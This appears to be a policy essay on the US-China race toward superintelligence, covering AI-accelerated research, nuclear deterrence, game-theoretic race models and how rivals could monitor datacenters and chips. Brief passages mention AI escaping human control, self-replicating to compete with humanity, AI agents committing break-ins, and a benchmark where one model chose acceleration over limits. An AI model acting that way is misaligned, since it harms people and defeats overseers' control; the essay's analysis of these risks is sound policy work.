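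Critics of MAIM have pointed out that the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a country that automated AI research could leap to superintelligence and leave the other far behind. They also say that most projections have such a recursion taking months to years to reach superintelligence, which makes its length as important as the lead. If the follower is nine months behind and the recursion takes three months, the leader will have superintelligence before its rival has begun. If the recursion takes two years, the follower will be well into its own when the leader finishes.

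In both cases, a follower that repeats the leader's path gets superintelligence nine months after the leader. The United States had the atomic bomb to itself for more than five times as long. To make its dominance last, the leader would therefore have to use those nine months to stop the follower. The United States never tried to stop the Soviet Union by force.

### The evidence in late 2026

ChinaTalk estimates a nine-month American lead after allowing for unreleased models, which are hard to judge from outside. Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the recent acceleration in AI progress is visible only in data that include these models. Outsiders know even less about Chinese labs' unreleased models.

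The best measurement of the pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, it found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up, which implies that AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

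Employees who used the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, but the company's models improved only about 1.9 times as fast as before. The employees may have overestimated their gains, since the productivity figure comes partly from informal polls. Even so, the difference supports the assumption that a very large increase in research labour produces a much smaller increase in progress. At 1.9 times the old pace, a nine-month lead equals about 17 months of earlier progress, compared with seven and a half years at ten times the old pace.

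Whether the pace will keep rising is disputed. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent this. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check METR's judgement on this point.

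Data on individual tasks are more mixed. METR also reported in November 2026 that the length of software task AI can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need, was doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached up to 27 hours. OpenAI reported the same month that when researchers gave its agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46 per cent unaided, twice the share in March. They thus succeeded about half the time on real research tasks of roughly three hours, a ninth of the 27 hours METR reported for software. If research tasks followed METR's trend, they would be about 11 months behind software tasks.

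In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that real research is falling further behind the forecasts, because OpenAI's own measure grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. OpenAI's agents also performed unevenly, succeeding 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Research will not be fully autonomous until AI can do all of this work.

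People still directed AI research at Anthropic in October, so the company's twofold speed-up came before any intelligence recursion in Hendrycks's sense. The speed-up shows that AI can make a lead more valuable, but not that a tenfold speed-up is possible or that the pace would hold once AI had taken over the easier work.

### Whether AI could cancel a nuclear deterrent

However far ahead a country gets in AI, it has reason to be careful with a rival that can destroy its cities. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, therefore ask whether AGI would break nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of dominance. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries in most contests but would still have to fear nuclear retaliation, while a state with a "strategic monopoly" would no longer have to fear it. Only a strategic monopoly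 would amount to a decisive strategic advantage over another nuclear power.

Before his Senate testimony, Mitre and his RAND colleague Joel Predd wrote a paper listing five hard security problems that AGI might create. The first was that "the sudden emergence of decisive wonder weapons" might give a large advantage to whichever state moved first. One of the most detailed replies is by the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks wonder weapons are too unlikely to justify an arms race or a preventive attack. His paper appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that RAND commissioned with Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

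Fearon argues that AI could cancel a nuclear deterrent only by enabling a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons almost simultaneously. Thousands of steps would have to go right the first time, and nobody can rehearse the whole operation. An AI, however intelligent, also cannot work out information it has no way to obtain, such as where a general will attack if the general decides by tossing a coin in private.

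The defender also has many countermeasures, several of them cheap. It can build decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or place weapons where an attacker will not look. Fearon reports a suggestion that countries worried about their submarines could move them into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Qinghai Lake, out of reach of hostile navies. A state facing a perfect missile shield could smuggle in small nuclear devices or send them by underwater drone. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences.

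Winter-Levy and Lalwani reach a similar conclusion after considering each kind of nuclear force. Radar is nearly useless under water, and submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with each other. A single submarine that escapes may carry as many as 200 warheads. AI is better suited to finding mobile launchers, because governments already have more satellite images than their analysts can study. But the defender can cover roads with netting, build dummy trucks, or drive the real ones faster. Lalwani adds that destroying a government's command system may not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country.

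Cold War experience does not entirely favour the defender, since it shows that a state can fall behind in protecting its deterrent. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. Winter-Levy cites research suggesting that the Soviet Union was slow to adapt, but he thinks the American advantage never came close to allowing a disarming strike.

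### How reliable a disarming strike would have to be

To eliminate a large nuclear arsenal, an attacker would need to be nearly certain of destroying each warhead. The Pentagon put China's stockpile in the low 600s at the end of 2024 and expected more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. If an attacker destroys each of *N* warheads independently with probability *r*, an average of *N*(1 − *r*) survive, and the chance that at least one survives is 1 − *r*<sup>*N*</sup>.

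| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average survivors out of 600 | Chance that at least one of 600 survives | Chance that at least one of 1,000 survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 6 | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 0.6 | 45% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.06 | 6% | 10% |

To be 99 per cent sure of destroying all 600, the attacker would need warheads that fail no more than about once in 60,000 uses, and few weapons of any kind are that reliable.

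But the outcomes would not be independent. Many warheads share a submarine or a storage site, and one method of detection might find every submarine or none. In an extreme case, the whole attack would depend on a single technique with a 99 per cent chance of destroying all 600 warheads and a 1 per cent chance of destroying none. The average number of survivors would still be six. Shared weaknesses can therefore make a perfect strike much more likely than in the table, but they can also leave the attacker facing many more warheads if the strike fails.

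Missile defence also reduces the share of warheads that the strike has to destroy. If the strike destroys 90 per cent of them, 60 remain, and a defence that stops 90 per cent of those lets six through, as many as would survive a 99 per cent strike with no defence. Two systems that are each 90 per cent effective are much easier to imagine than one that is 99 per cent effective. At present, however, even the defence is not close to 90 per cent. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

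Governments also disagree with many academics about how much destruction is enough to deter. Winter-Levy explains that most academic theorists see little benefit in destroying 90 per cent of an enemy's weapons, because the rest would still devastate the attacker. American policy has long put more weight on limiting damage, since losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A president who took this view might be bolder in a crisis if the United States could destroy 99 per cent of a rival's weapons, even without any wish to do so. That would still not be dominance, because the rival could inflict terrible damage whenever its survival was at stake.

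### Whether AI could make such a strike affordable

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that expense, rather than physics, has prevented disarming strikes. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leading country could then afford radar satellites that detect submarines' wakes, underwater drones that follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads, which Pimpale thinks would reduce the deaths from a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands and make leaders less reluctant to order one.

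He gives the example of a missile that costs $1 million and an interceptor that costs $10 million. The defender cannot keep up at those prices, because the attacker can always add missiles more cheaply than the defender can add interceptors. An interceptor that cost $100,000 would reverse the advantage, but that would require a hundredfold fall in price. The tenfold fall that Pimpale forecasts would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile.

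Even a tenfold fall in costs looks difficult on Pimpale's own evidence. He cites the accounts of two rocket companies, where research, development and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for nothing, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. For a tenfold fall, AI would also have to remove most of the cost of parts, assembly and launches. Pimpale replies that parts are expensive largely because of the research and testing behind them, which is plausible for satellite instruments but less so for fuel.

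His argument also depends on the defender having much weaker AI. AI would also make engineering cheaper for a country nine months behind, and some countermeasures cost very little. That country might still struggle to keep up if it had to build submarines while the leader built drones.

Speed therefore matters more than whether a perfect strike is possible in principle. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress turns into military advantage with how fast other states can adapt. If the advantage comes first, rivals' deterrents are vulnerable until they adapt. Satellites and interceptors take years to build, and rivals would see them. Better analysis of existing intelligence is more worrying, because a country could suddenly, without other states knowing, become able to find mobile launchers in images it already had.

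In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, opinions differ on whether speed is dangerous. Sarah Kreps thinks the long period of uncertainty before AGI is more dangerous than AGI's arrival, so a faster race might be safer if countries were open about their progress. Miles Brundage replies that haste leads companies and governments to neglect safety and security. For a nuclear deterrent, slower AI progress is clearly safer, because it gives the defender time to repair any weakness.

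### What a leader could do without disarming its rivals

Nuclear weapons protect a country's survival much better than they protect its influence. Fearon's example is North Korea. It has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, but the United States can neither safely invade it nor make it give up its weapons. He compares a conflict between conventional powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and one between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the side that cares more can bid a higher risk of nuclear war. Even if AI transformed the stronger state's economy, the weaker state could still outbid it when its own existence was at stake.

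An AI lead could matter a great deal in lesser disputes. Fearon accepts that better targeting might help a state seize territory that its nuclear rival does not consider vital, and he mentions a Chinese attack on Taiwan as a case where AI could help the attacker. He also thinks a one-sided ability to disable an enemy's military communications could be very powerful, at least for a while. Most countries have no nuclear weapons of their own to deter a state with far better AI.

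North Korea's position would also be dreadful for China or the United States. North Korea keeps its government and territory but has little say in anything else. Winter-Levy points out that technological superiority does not always bring political control, citing the American defeats in Vietnam and Afghanistan. Still, a country that led the world economy, set global technical standards and could defeat any country without nuclear weapons would be dominant in most ordinary senses. Leaders might run large risks to obtain that position, or to deny it to a rival, even if they did not believe a disarming strike was possible.

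### What would settle the question

Part of the disagreement is about things people can measure. If AI research compounds, later versions of METR's assessment should show the pace rising well beyond twice the old rate, and new models should arrive faster even if computing power grows no faster than before. If American progress stays near twice the old rate while OpenAI's agents master the easier research tasks, that would suggest a bottleneck. Anthropic could help by publishing more of the evidence it redacted, though some of that evidence might also help its competitors.

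The gap between American and Chinese models is another test of whether a lead reinforces itself. If it does, the gap should grow as American labs automate more of their research, after accounting for differences in access to chips and for what Chinese labs copy. If China stays about nine months behind through several rounds of faster American progress, a lasting lead will look less likely, although nine months may by then mean a larger difference in capability.

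The military question is harder to test, but governments can test parts of it. A navy can find out whether new sensors and AI would expose its own submarines. Winter-Levy considers American submarines extremely hard to find, so if the US Navy could repeatedly find them at sea while their crews tried to hide, that would be strong evidence that other countries' submarines were in danger too. The navy would probably keep the result secret. Governments can also measure how long it takes to turn an AI-generated design into weapons that work in the field, which would show whether nine months is enough to matter.

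No exercise could show that every part of a disarming strike would work at once against an enemy trying to prevent it. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe a claim that an AI had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. The president would have to trust a system that nobody had tested in a real attack, and one surviving submarine would prove it wrong.

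## What game theory says about the incentive to race

A government that doubts AI would bring lasting dominance may still race because it expects its rival to race. In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears, that America must slow down before it builds an AI that escapes human control, but it can't unless China does, and China won't. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can help explain the incentives in this argument, but determining whether China is racing requires evidence.

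### Caution or speed

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model the race as a single decision. Two countries each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop AGI cautiously or to accelerate, which means putting less effort into reducing risk. They define AGI as a technology so far beyond existing AI that its rewards are on a different scale, and they assume that exactly one country develops it.

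First place is worth *A*. Second place is worth a smaller amount, *B*, because the loser can still adopt the winner's technology. Two countries that choose the same pace have an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. Any acceleration costs both countries *c* when AGI arrives. This cost stands for dangers such as loss of control, new weapons of mass destruction and war between great powers. The expected payoffs are:

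- Both cautious: (*A* + *B*)/2 each.
- One accelerates: it gets (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*, and the cautious country gets *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c*.
- Both accelerate: (*A* + *B*)/2 − *c* each.

Subtraction shows what a country gains by accelerating. If its rival is cautious, it gains

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*.

If its rival is accelerating, it gains

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

The danger *c* drops out when the rival accelerates, because the country will pay it whatever it does.

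Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3. Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 70 per cent. The prizes differ by 80, so the extra 20 percentage points are worth 16. The type of game changes when *c* exceeds 16.

| | *c* = 10 | *c* = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cautious | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates | 66 for it, 34 for the cautious country | 51 for it, 19 for the cautious country |
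| Both accelerate | 50 each | 35 each |

With *c* at 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, a game that two RAND mathematicians devised in 1950. In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both kept silent. Here each country does better by accelerating, whether its rival is cautious (66 rather than 60) or also accelerates (50 rather than 34). Both therefore accelerate and get 50 each, although each would get 60 if both were cautious. A promise to be cautious would not help by itself, since each country would gain by breaking it.

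With *c* at 25, a country that expects its rival to be cautious prefers caution too, by 60 to 51. Mutual caution is now an equilibrium, meaning neither country can gain by changing its choice alone, but mutual acceleration is still one too. Game theorists call this a coordination game, and the difficulty is getting both countries to the better outcome at the same time.

If the rival accelerates, accelerating too yields a payoff 16 higher than restraint in both columns, and would do so even if *c* were a thousand. In this model, shared danger alone never makes one-sided restraint worthwhile.

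The greater the danger, the less confident a country needs to be in its rival to choose caution. Suppose a country thinks its rival will be cautious with probability *q*. Caution gains the country *c* − 16 if the rival is also cautious and loses it 16 if not, so caution is better when *q* is greater than 16/*c*. If *c* is 25, the country must be more than 64 per cent confident in its rival. If *c* is 160, it need only be more than 10 per cent confident. Reassurance is therefore more likely to work when both sides take the danger seriously.

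### When the choice comes up again

Real governments can change their minds from one round to the next. If two countries know how many times they will play a prisoner's dilemma, cooperation still fails, because neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither has one in the round before it, and so on back to the first. If they don't know when the game will end, the threat of later retaliation can keep them cooperating.

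AGI complicates this because its arrival ends the game. Abraham and colleagues therefore give each round a fixed chance of producing AGI, and let countries earn returns from ordinary AI until then. Suppose first that each country picks one pace and keeps to it. In the example with *c* at 10 and a one-in-ten chance of AGI each round, mutual caution holds only if a cautious country earns about 0.7 more per round than it would by accelerating alone. If the chance of AGI is one in two, the difference has to be 6. This condition is hard to meet because a company that releases better models sooner will usually earn more.

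Cooperation is easier if countries can respond to each other. Under a strategy called grim trigger, both stay cautious until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. Suppose interim returns are the same at either pace. A country that breaks the agreement can expect 66 if AGI arrives in that round, but only 50 if it doesn't, because its rival will then accelerate too. If the chance of AGI in that round is one in ten, cheating is worth 51.6 on average, less than the 60 from keeping the agreement. A country gains by cheating only if the chance that AGI arrives before its rival can respond is above 62.5 per cent.

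The threat behind this arrangement is also easier to believe than a threat of nuclear retaliation, because a state whose rival has sped up gains 16 by carrying out its threat to speed up too.

This result depends on the rival noticing cheating within a round and on the chance of AGI staying low. If both countries expect that chance to rise above 62.5 per cent one day, each can foresee the agreement collapsing and may want to leave first. Restraint is therefore easiest to maintain while AGI looks distant, but governments also feel the least need for it then.

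### When states can sabotage as well as race

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, reaches more pessimistic results. Root models the United States and China as players who can sabotage each other. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in a single round each does best by adopting a policy of sabotage. He then adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and each addition makes the rivalry less stable. He finds conditions for cooperation only when he includes risks that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, proliferation and AI with aims of its own.

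Repeating the game makes cooperation easier in one RAND model and harder in the other. A likely reason is that retaliation requires a next round, and a rival that has a wonder weapon or has struck first may prevent one. Supporters of MAIM hope the threat of sabotage will be enough to deter rivals, but in Root's basic game both states choose to carry out sabotage.

### Whether a large enough catastrophe would stop the race

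Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a terrible danger will not restrain everybody in the AI race the way the danger of nuclear war did, contrary to what most people expect. His model covers a race that has already begun, in which the loser gets almost nothing and a disaster would ruin both sides. The harm from the disaster appears in both players' payoffs and cancels out, just as *c* does once the rival accelerates. A bigger catastrophe therefore delays no one and only widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", the range of conditions in which rational players deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by it.

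Nuclear deterrence avoids this trap because a state that does not attack can usually expect not to suffer retaliation. In Tan's race, however, restraint does not protect a competitor, because its rival may cause the same disaster.

He proposes two remedies, and both work in the RAND example. The first is a penalty only on whoever acts unsafely. With *c* at 10, a penalty of more than 6 on accelerating would make mutual caution stable, and one of more than 16 would make caution the best choice whatever the rival did. The second is to share the prize. If the winner had to give the loser a little more than 15, the gap between first and second place would shrink from 80 to under 50, and the prisoner's dilemma would become a coordination game. No court can impose either remedy on a great power, so governments would have to agree to them or enforce them by threats.

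Tan also predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race. Events since July fit this prediction fairly well. The break-ins by AI agents helped persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown, but neither the US nor the Chinese government has limited how fast its companies may develop AI.

Roussel and colleagues change one assumption and get a different answer. In their model, the danger comes only from the winner, so everyone is safe if a cautious state wins. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, while pausing carries none. They set the value of winning safely at 1, of catastrophe at −*C*, and of losing at 0 if the winner takes everything.

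If two states are equally capable, and racing while the rival pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent, the formulas make a mutual pause stable once *C* is above about 1.6. Pausing while the rival races is in a state's interest once *C* is above about 8.9. That threshold would fall to about 2.2 if racing raised the chance of winning only to 68 per cent. A government that considers extinction much worse than defeat could therefore stop unilaterally out of self-interest. One that believed "Better dead than Red" would put *C* at zero or below and would race against an equal rival.

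When one state is well ahead, the model can produce an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion", in which the leader pauses while the follower races. This happens, for example, when *C* is 2 and the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both moved at the same pace. The leader can pause because it will probably win anyway, but the follower has little chance unless it races. American opponents of a slowdown fear this outcome, and it can happen even when both governments agree about the danger.

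The disagreement over one-sided restraint is about whether the danger ends once a careful developer wins the race. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the loser might still build its own superintelligence. If Chinese developers did so nine months after American ones, American caution would have removed only part of the risk. One-sided restraint is probably worth more than it is in the RAND model, but less than these thresholds suggest.

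### Chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. A driver who swerves while the other keeps going is humiliated, but a crash is worse for both. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, a player who is certain the other will keep going prefers to swerve.

Abraham and colleagues find that their model becomes chicken only under unrealistic conditions, such as acceleration benefiting the world. But they assume that two accelerating countries are no more dangerous than one, and they list this among the assumptions worth changing. If *c* is 10 when one country accelerates and 30 when both do, a lone accelerator still gets 66 and its cautious rival 34, but two accelerators now get only 30 each. A country whose rival accelerates is then better off staying cautious, which makes the game chicken.

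How governments bargain depends on which game they are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each government already expects its rival to refuse to slow down, so it learns nothing new from a refusal. In chicken, a government gets its best outcome by convincing its rival that it will never slow down. Both therefore have a reason to sound immovable, and each may believe the other too late to avoid disaster. President Trump's statement that he would not be "putting on brakes" is consistent with either game.

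Kluth thinks chicken fits AI better than the prisoner's dilemma, because a prisoner's dilemma can become stable when it is played repeatedly, and AI is changing too fast for stability. He would prefer that the two powers play stag hunt, in which hunters who cooperate catch a stag and one who defects gets only a rabbit. Stag hunt has the same structure as the RAND model when danger is high. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how AI models behave in such games, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, brinkmanship as chicken and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma about autonomous weapons, Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose to accept limits.

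One reason for the confusion is that a single rivalry can contain several games. The blog post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* points out that building nuclear weapons and using them are different decisions. Suppose building them lowers a state's payoff by 1, and a state that alone has them can take 2 from the other. Each state then does better by building, whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if neither built, so the decision to build is a prisoner's dilemma. Using the weapons against a state that can retaliate, however, would be ruinous. The superpowers built them and then refrained from using them. With AI, a disaster could happen during development, before any separate decision about use.

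### What rivals should know about each other

Abraham and colleagues conclude that countries need ways to share information and verify each other's conduct, but an older model suggests that some information is dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. The teams' "enmity" varies between runs of the model, from 0, where they don't mind who wins, to 1, where they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

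In a race between two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2, the risk of disaster depends on what the teams know. If neither knows its own capability or its rival's, both take every precaution and the risk is zero. If each knows only its own capability, the risk is 33 per cent. If each knows both, the risk is 42 per cent. Teams that discover they are closely matched know that a small cut in safety could decide the race.

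Making capabilities public can sometimes lower the risk. When enmity is 0.5 and capabilities range from 0 to 0.5, so that recklessness counts for more than skill, the risk is 78 per cent if teams know only their own capability and 67 per cent if every team's capability is public. Complete ignorance is still safest, at 50 per cent, but no company or intelligence service will choose it.

The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to. Armstrong and colleagues are concerned with information about who is ahead, while the RAND researchers want countries to know whether their rivals are being careful. A country that learns its rival is keeping an agreement has less reason to break it. But an inspector who checks how carefully a laboratory works may also learn how advanced it is.

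The older model also suggests how large a lead over China would let the United States slow down. Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington this question, and nobody had a clear answer beyond "larger". In the model, when capabilities are public and enmity is at its maximum, a leader can take every precaution once its lead equals the most time a rival could gain by dropping all of its own precautions. If dropping them would gain China four months, a four-month lead is enough, and with less enmity a smaller lead would do. Nobody has measured how much time a rival would gain this way, but people could estimate it.

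### Players, beliefs and prizes

All these models treat each competitor as a single decision-maker. The RAND paper assumes that countries steer their companies, but in the United States the companies mostly make the decisions, and they compete with one another as well as with China. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, going from two ignorant teams to five raises the risk of disaster from zero to 60 per cent, with enmity at 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2. Elections also affect the incentive to race, because a president who leaves office in two years may care more about winning the race than about a danger ten years away.

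Companies also influence what governments believe the prize is worth, and they can collect much of *A* while the rest of the world bears most of *c*. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that the day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Scale AI's Alexandr Wang took out a full-page newspaper ad telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Two months later Wang co-authored "Superintelligence Strategy", which warned against a race for dominance.

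The RAND model also assumes that both countries judge the danger alike. Suppose instead that the United States puts *c* at 25 and China puts it at 10. China will accelerate whatever the United States does. The United States would prefer that both be cautious, but it expects China to accelerate and so accelerates too. The less worried country therefore determines the outcome, and evidence of danger won't prevent a race unless it convinces both countries.

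China's leaders worry about AI, though often about risks other than losing control of it. In September 2026 the State Security Minister, Chen Yixin, published one of Beijing's most detailed warnings about AI. According to NDTV Profit's *China Spy Chief Warns Of AI Risks As Anthropic CEO Urges Brakes*, he was mainly concerned with political control, foreign threats and dependence on foreign technology. But Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) quotes China's internet regulator, which warned in 2025 that AI might replicate itself and compete with humanity for control. Some engineers at Chinese laboratories told Mint that this threat seemed distant, partly because their own models were behind.

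In November, the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* went further and warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that, in one specialist's view, no outlet of such authority had used stronger language on the subject. The *Qiushi* article did not call for a slowdown. Beliefs in the two countries may be converging, but in a coordination game each government also needs to know that the other is worried enough to hold back.

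The last doubtful assumption is that exactly one country wins. If both develop AGI within months of each other, *B* includes the value of the loser's own AGI, so the incentive to race is smaller. If following is so cheap that *B* exceeds *A*, caution becomes the best choice whatever the rival does. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) raises another possibility, that AGI might arrive too gradually for anyone to say who was first. Governments would then compete for a long series of small leads, with many chances to respond to each other.

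### Whether China is racing for AGI

Kyle Chan, a China scholar at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve manufacturing, health care, research and public services, and that AGI is not their goal. Chan (2026) described China as racing instead towards cheaper models, wider adoption and better robots. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) had made a similar case the previous September and argued that the companies racing for AGI were American.

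Spending partly supports Chan's argument. Alibaba planned to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, about nine times as much per company per year. But Chinese companies also have less money and cannot freely buy the best chips, as Chan acknowledges, so they may want to spend more than they do. China's crash programme to make its own advanced chips, which Chan compares to the Manhattan Project, would help with either aim.

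Other evidence suggests that China is also pursuing AGI. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that Chinese policy only looks practical, and that the state builds computing centres and funds research while expecting companies to deploy breakthroughs at scale. It quotes Alibaba's chief executive, who called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. DeepSeek planned to at least double the size of its departments to help develop AGI, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US*, and Zhipu intended to spend the proceeds of a share sale for the same purpose.

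China's official language has also changed. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 calls for exploring paths to AGI and lists this separately from work on general-purpose models. In an earlier article, *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", because the plan's summary leaves AGI out and the government's targets are still mostly about putting AI to use. Many of the Chinese scientists who want AGI think it will need robots that learn from the physical world, which would take longer than automating software research.

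Qian also shows why statements of intent are a poor guide to what AI developers are doing. In February 2026 MiniMax, which has a reputation for caring only about business, said that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. A state-backed institute in Shanghai reported a system that had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Neither called this recursive self-improvement, although American laboratories would recognise it as that. By November, according to jacquesthibs, Zhipu was openly saying that it wanted its next model to be "fully self-training".

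CNAS concludes that AGI is rising among Beijing's priorities but is not the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley, and that seems the best reading of the evidence. Several Chinese companies are racing, with their government's support. This falls well short of showing that China will race whatever America does. But in the RAND model, a country counts as accelerating whenever it neglects safety for speed, even if its only aim is better factories.

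Officials in Beijing can more easily judge whether the United States is racing. The White House called its AI plan "Winning the Race", and President Trump has refused to slow down. If Chinese leaders apply the RAND model to that evidence, they would conclude that their best response is to accelerate.

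## Could rivals see a dangerous AI project in time?

Two countries can agree to hold back from a race only if each can tell whether the other is keeping the agreement. Threats of sabotage also depend on detection, since a government has to notice a project before it can stop it. In both cases, rivals also need to know each other's red lines, which are acts that a state has said, or let others understand, would provoke a response.

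### Three inspections or seven

The superpowers could limit missile launchers in 1972 partly because a silo is large, stays in one place and is hard to mistake for anything else. Each side could count the other's silos by satellite without permission, and finding silos has since become easier. In 2021 American researchers found about 120 under construction in a Chinese desert by studying commercial satellite images.

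Underground nuclear tests were harder to monitor. Seismometer readings did not always distinguish a test from an earthquake, so a complete ban on testing would have needed inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was offering three visits a year and the United States wanted seven. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, treats this dispute as a lesson for anyone designing limits on AI. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not seismologists' figures. Every visit was also a chance to spy. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty that the superpowers signed that August left out underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors.

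Science mattered somewhat more than this suggests, because better instruments narrowed the gap, though they did not close it. The United States had wanted about 20 inspections a year in 1960, and it lowered the number partly because new research had found fewer Soviet earthquakes that looked like tests.

The United States and the Soviet Union later agreed on a limit for nuclear tests before they agreed on how to measure it, and a dispute followed. Their 1974 treaty capped underground tests at 150 kilotons. In the 1980s the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the cap. Many seismologists thought the government was overestimating the size of the explosions, because the hard rock under the main Soviet test site carried shock waves better than the ground in Nevada. In 1988 the two countries measured explosions at each other's sites, and the results largely supported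 the seismologists. A limit on compute could lead to the same kind of accusation if rivals hadn't agreed on how to measure it.

### What outsiders can see

Daley borrows a comparison between missile silos and biotechnology from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or germs for a weapon, so inspectors find it hard to tell what it is for. It may also stand in a factory full of commercial secrets, which gives its owner good reason to keep inspectors out. A large AI datacenter falls between the two because it is as hard to hide as a silo but has as many uses as a fermenter.

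AI datacenters have conspicuous cooling equipment and use a great deal of power. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find datacenters above 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. New chips are also fairly easy to track, because one company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, three make the memory they need, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them.

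Finding the chips that already exist is harder. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, but it could match only about 3 million, or 15 per cent of the world total, to specific buildings. It used public sources and looked only for large sites, so an intelligence service should do better. Even so, hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, have no known owner. Someone could divide 300,000 of them among 30 buildings, each about the size at which satellite detection becomes unreliable. But running all 30 as one machine would be slow and difficult, and each building would leave a trail of permits, employees and electricity bills.

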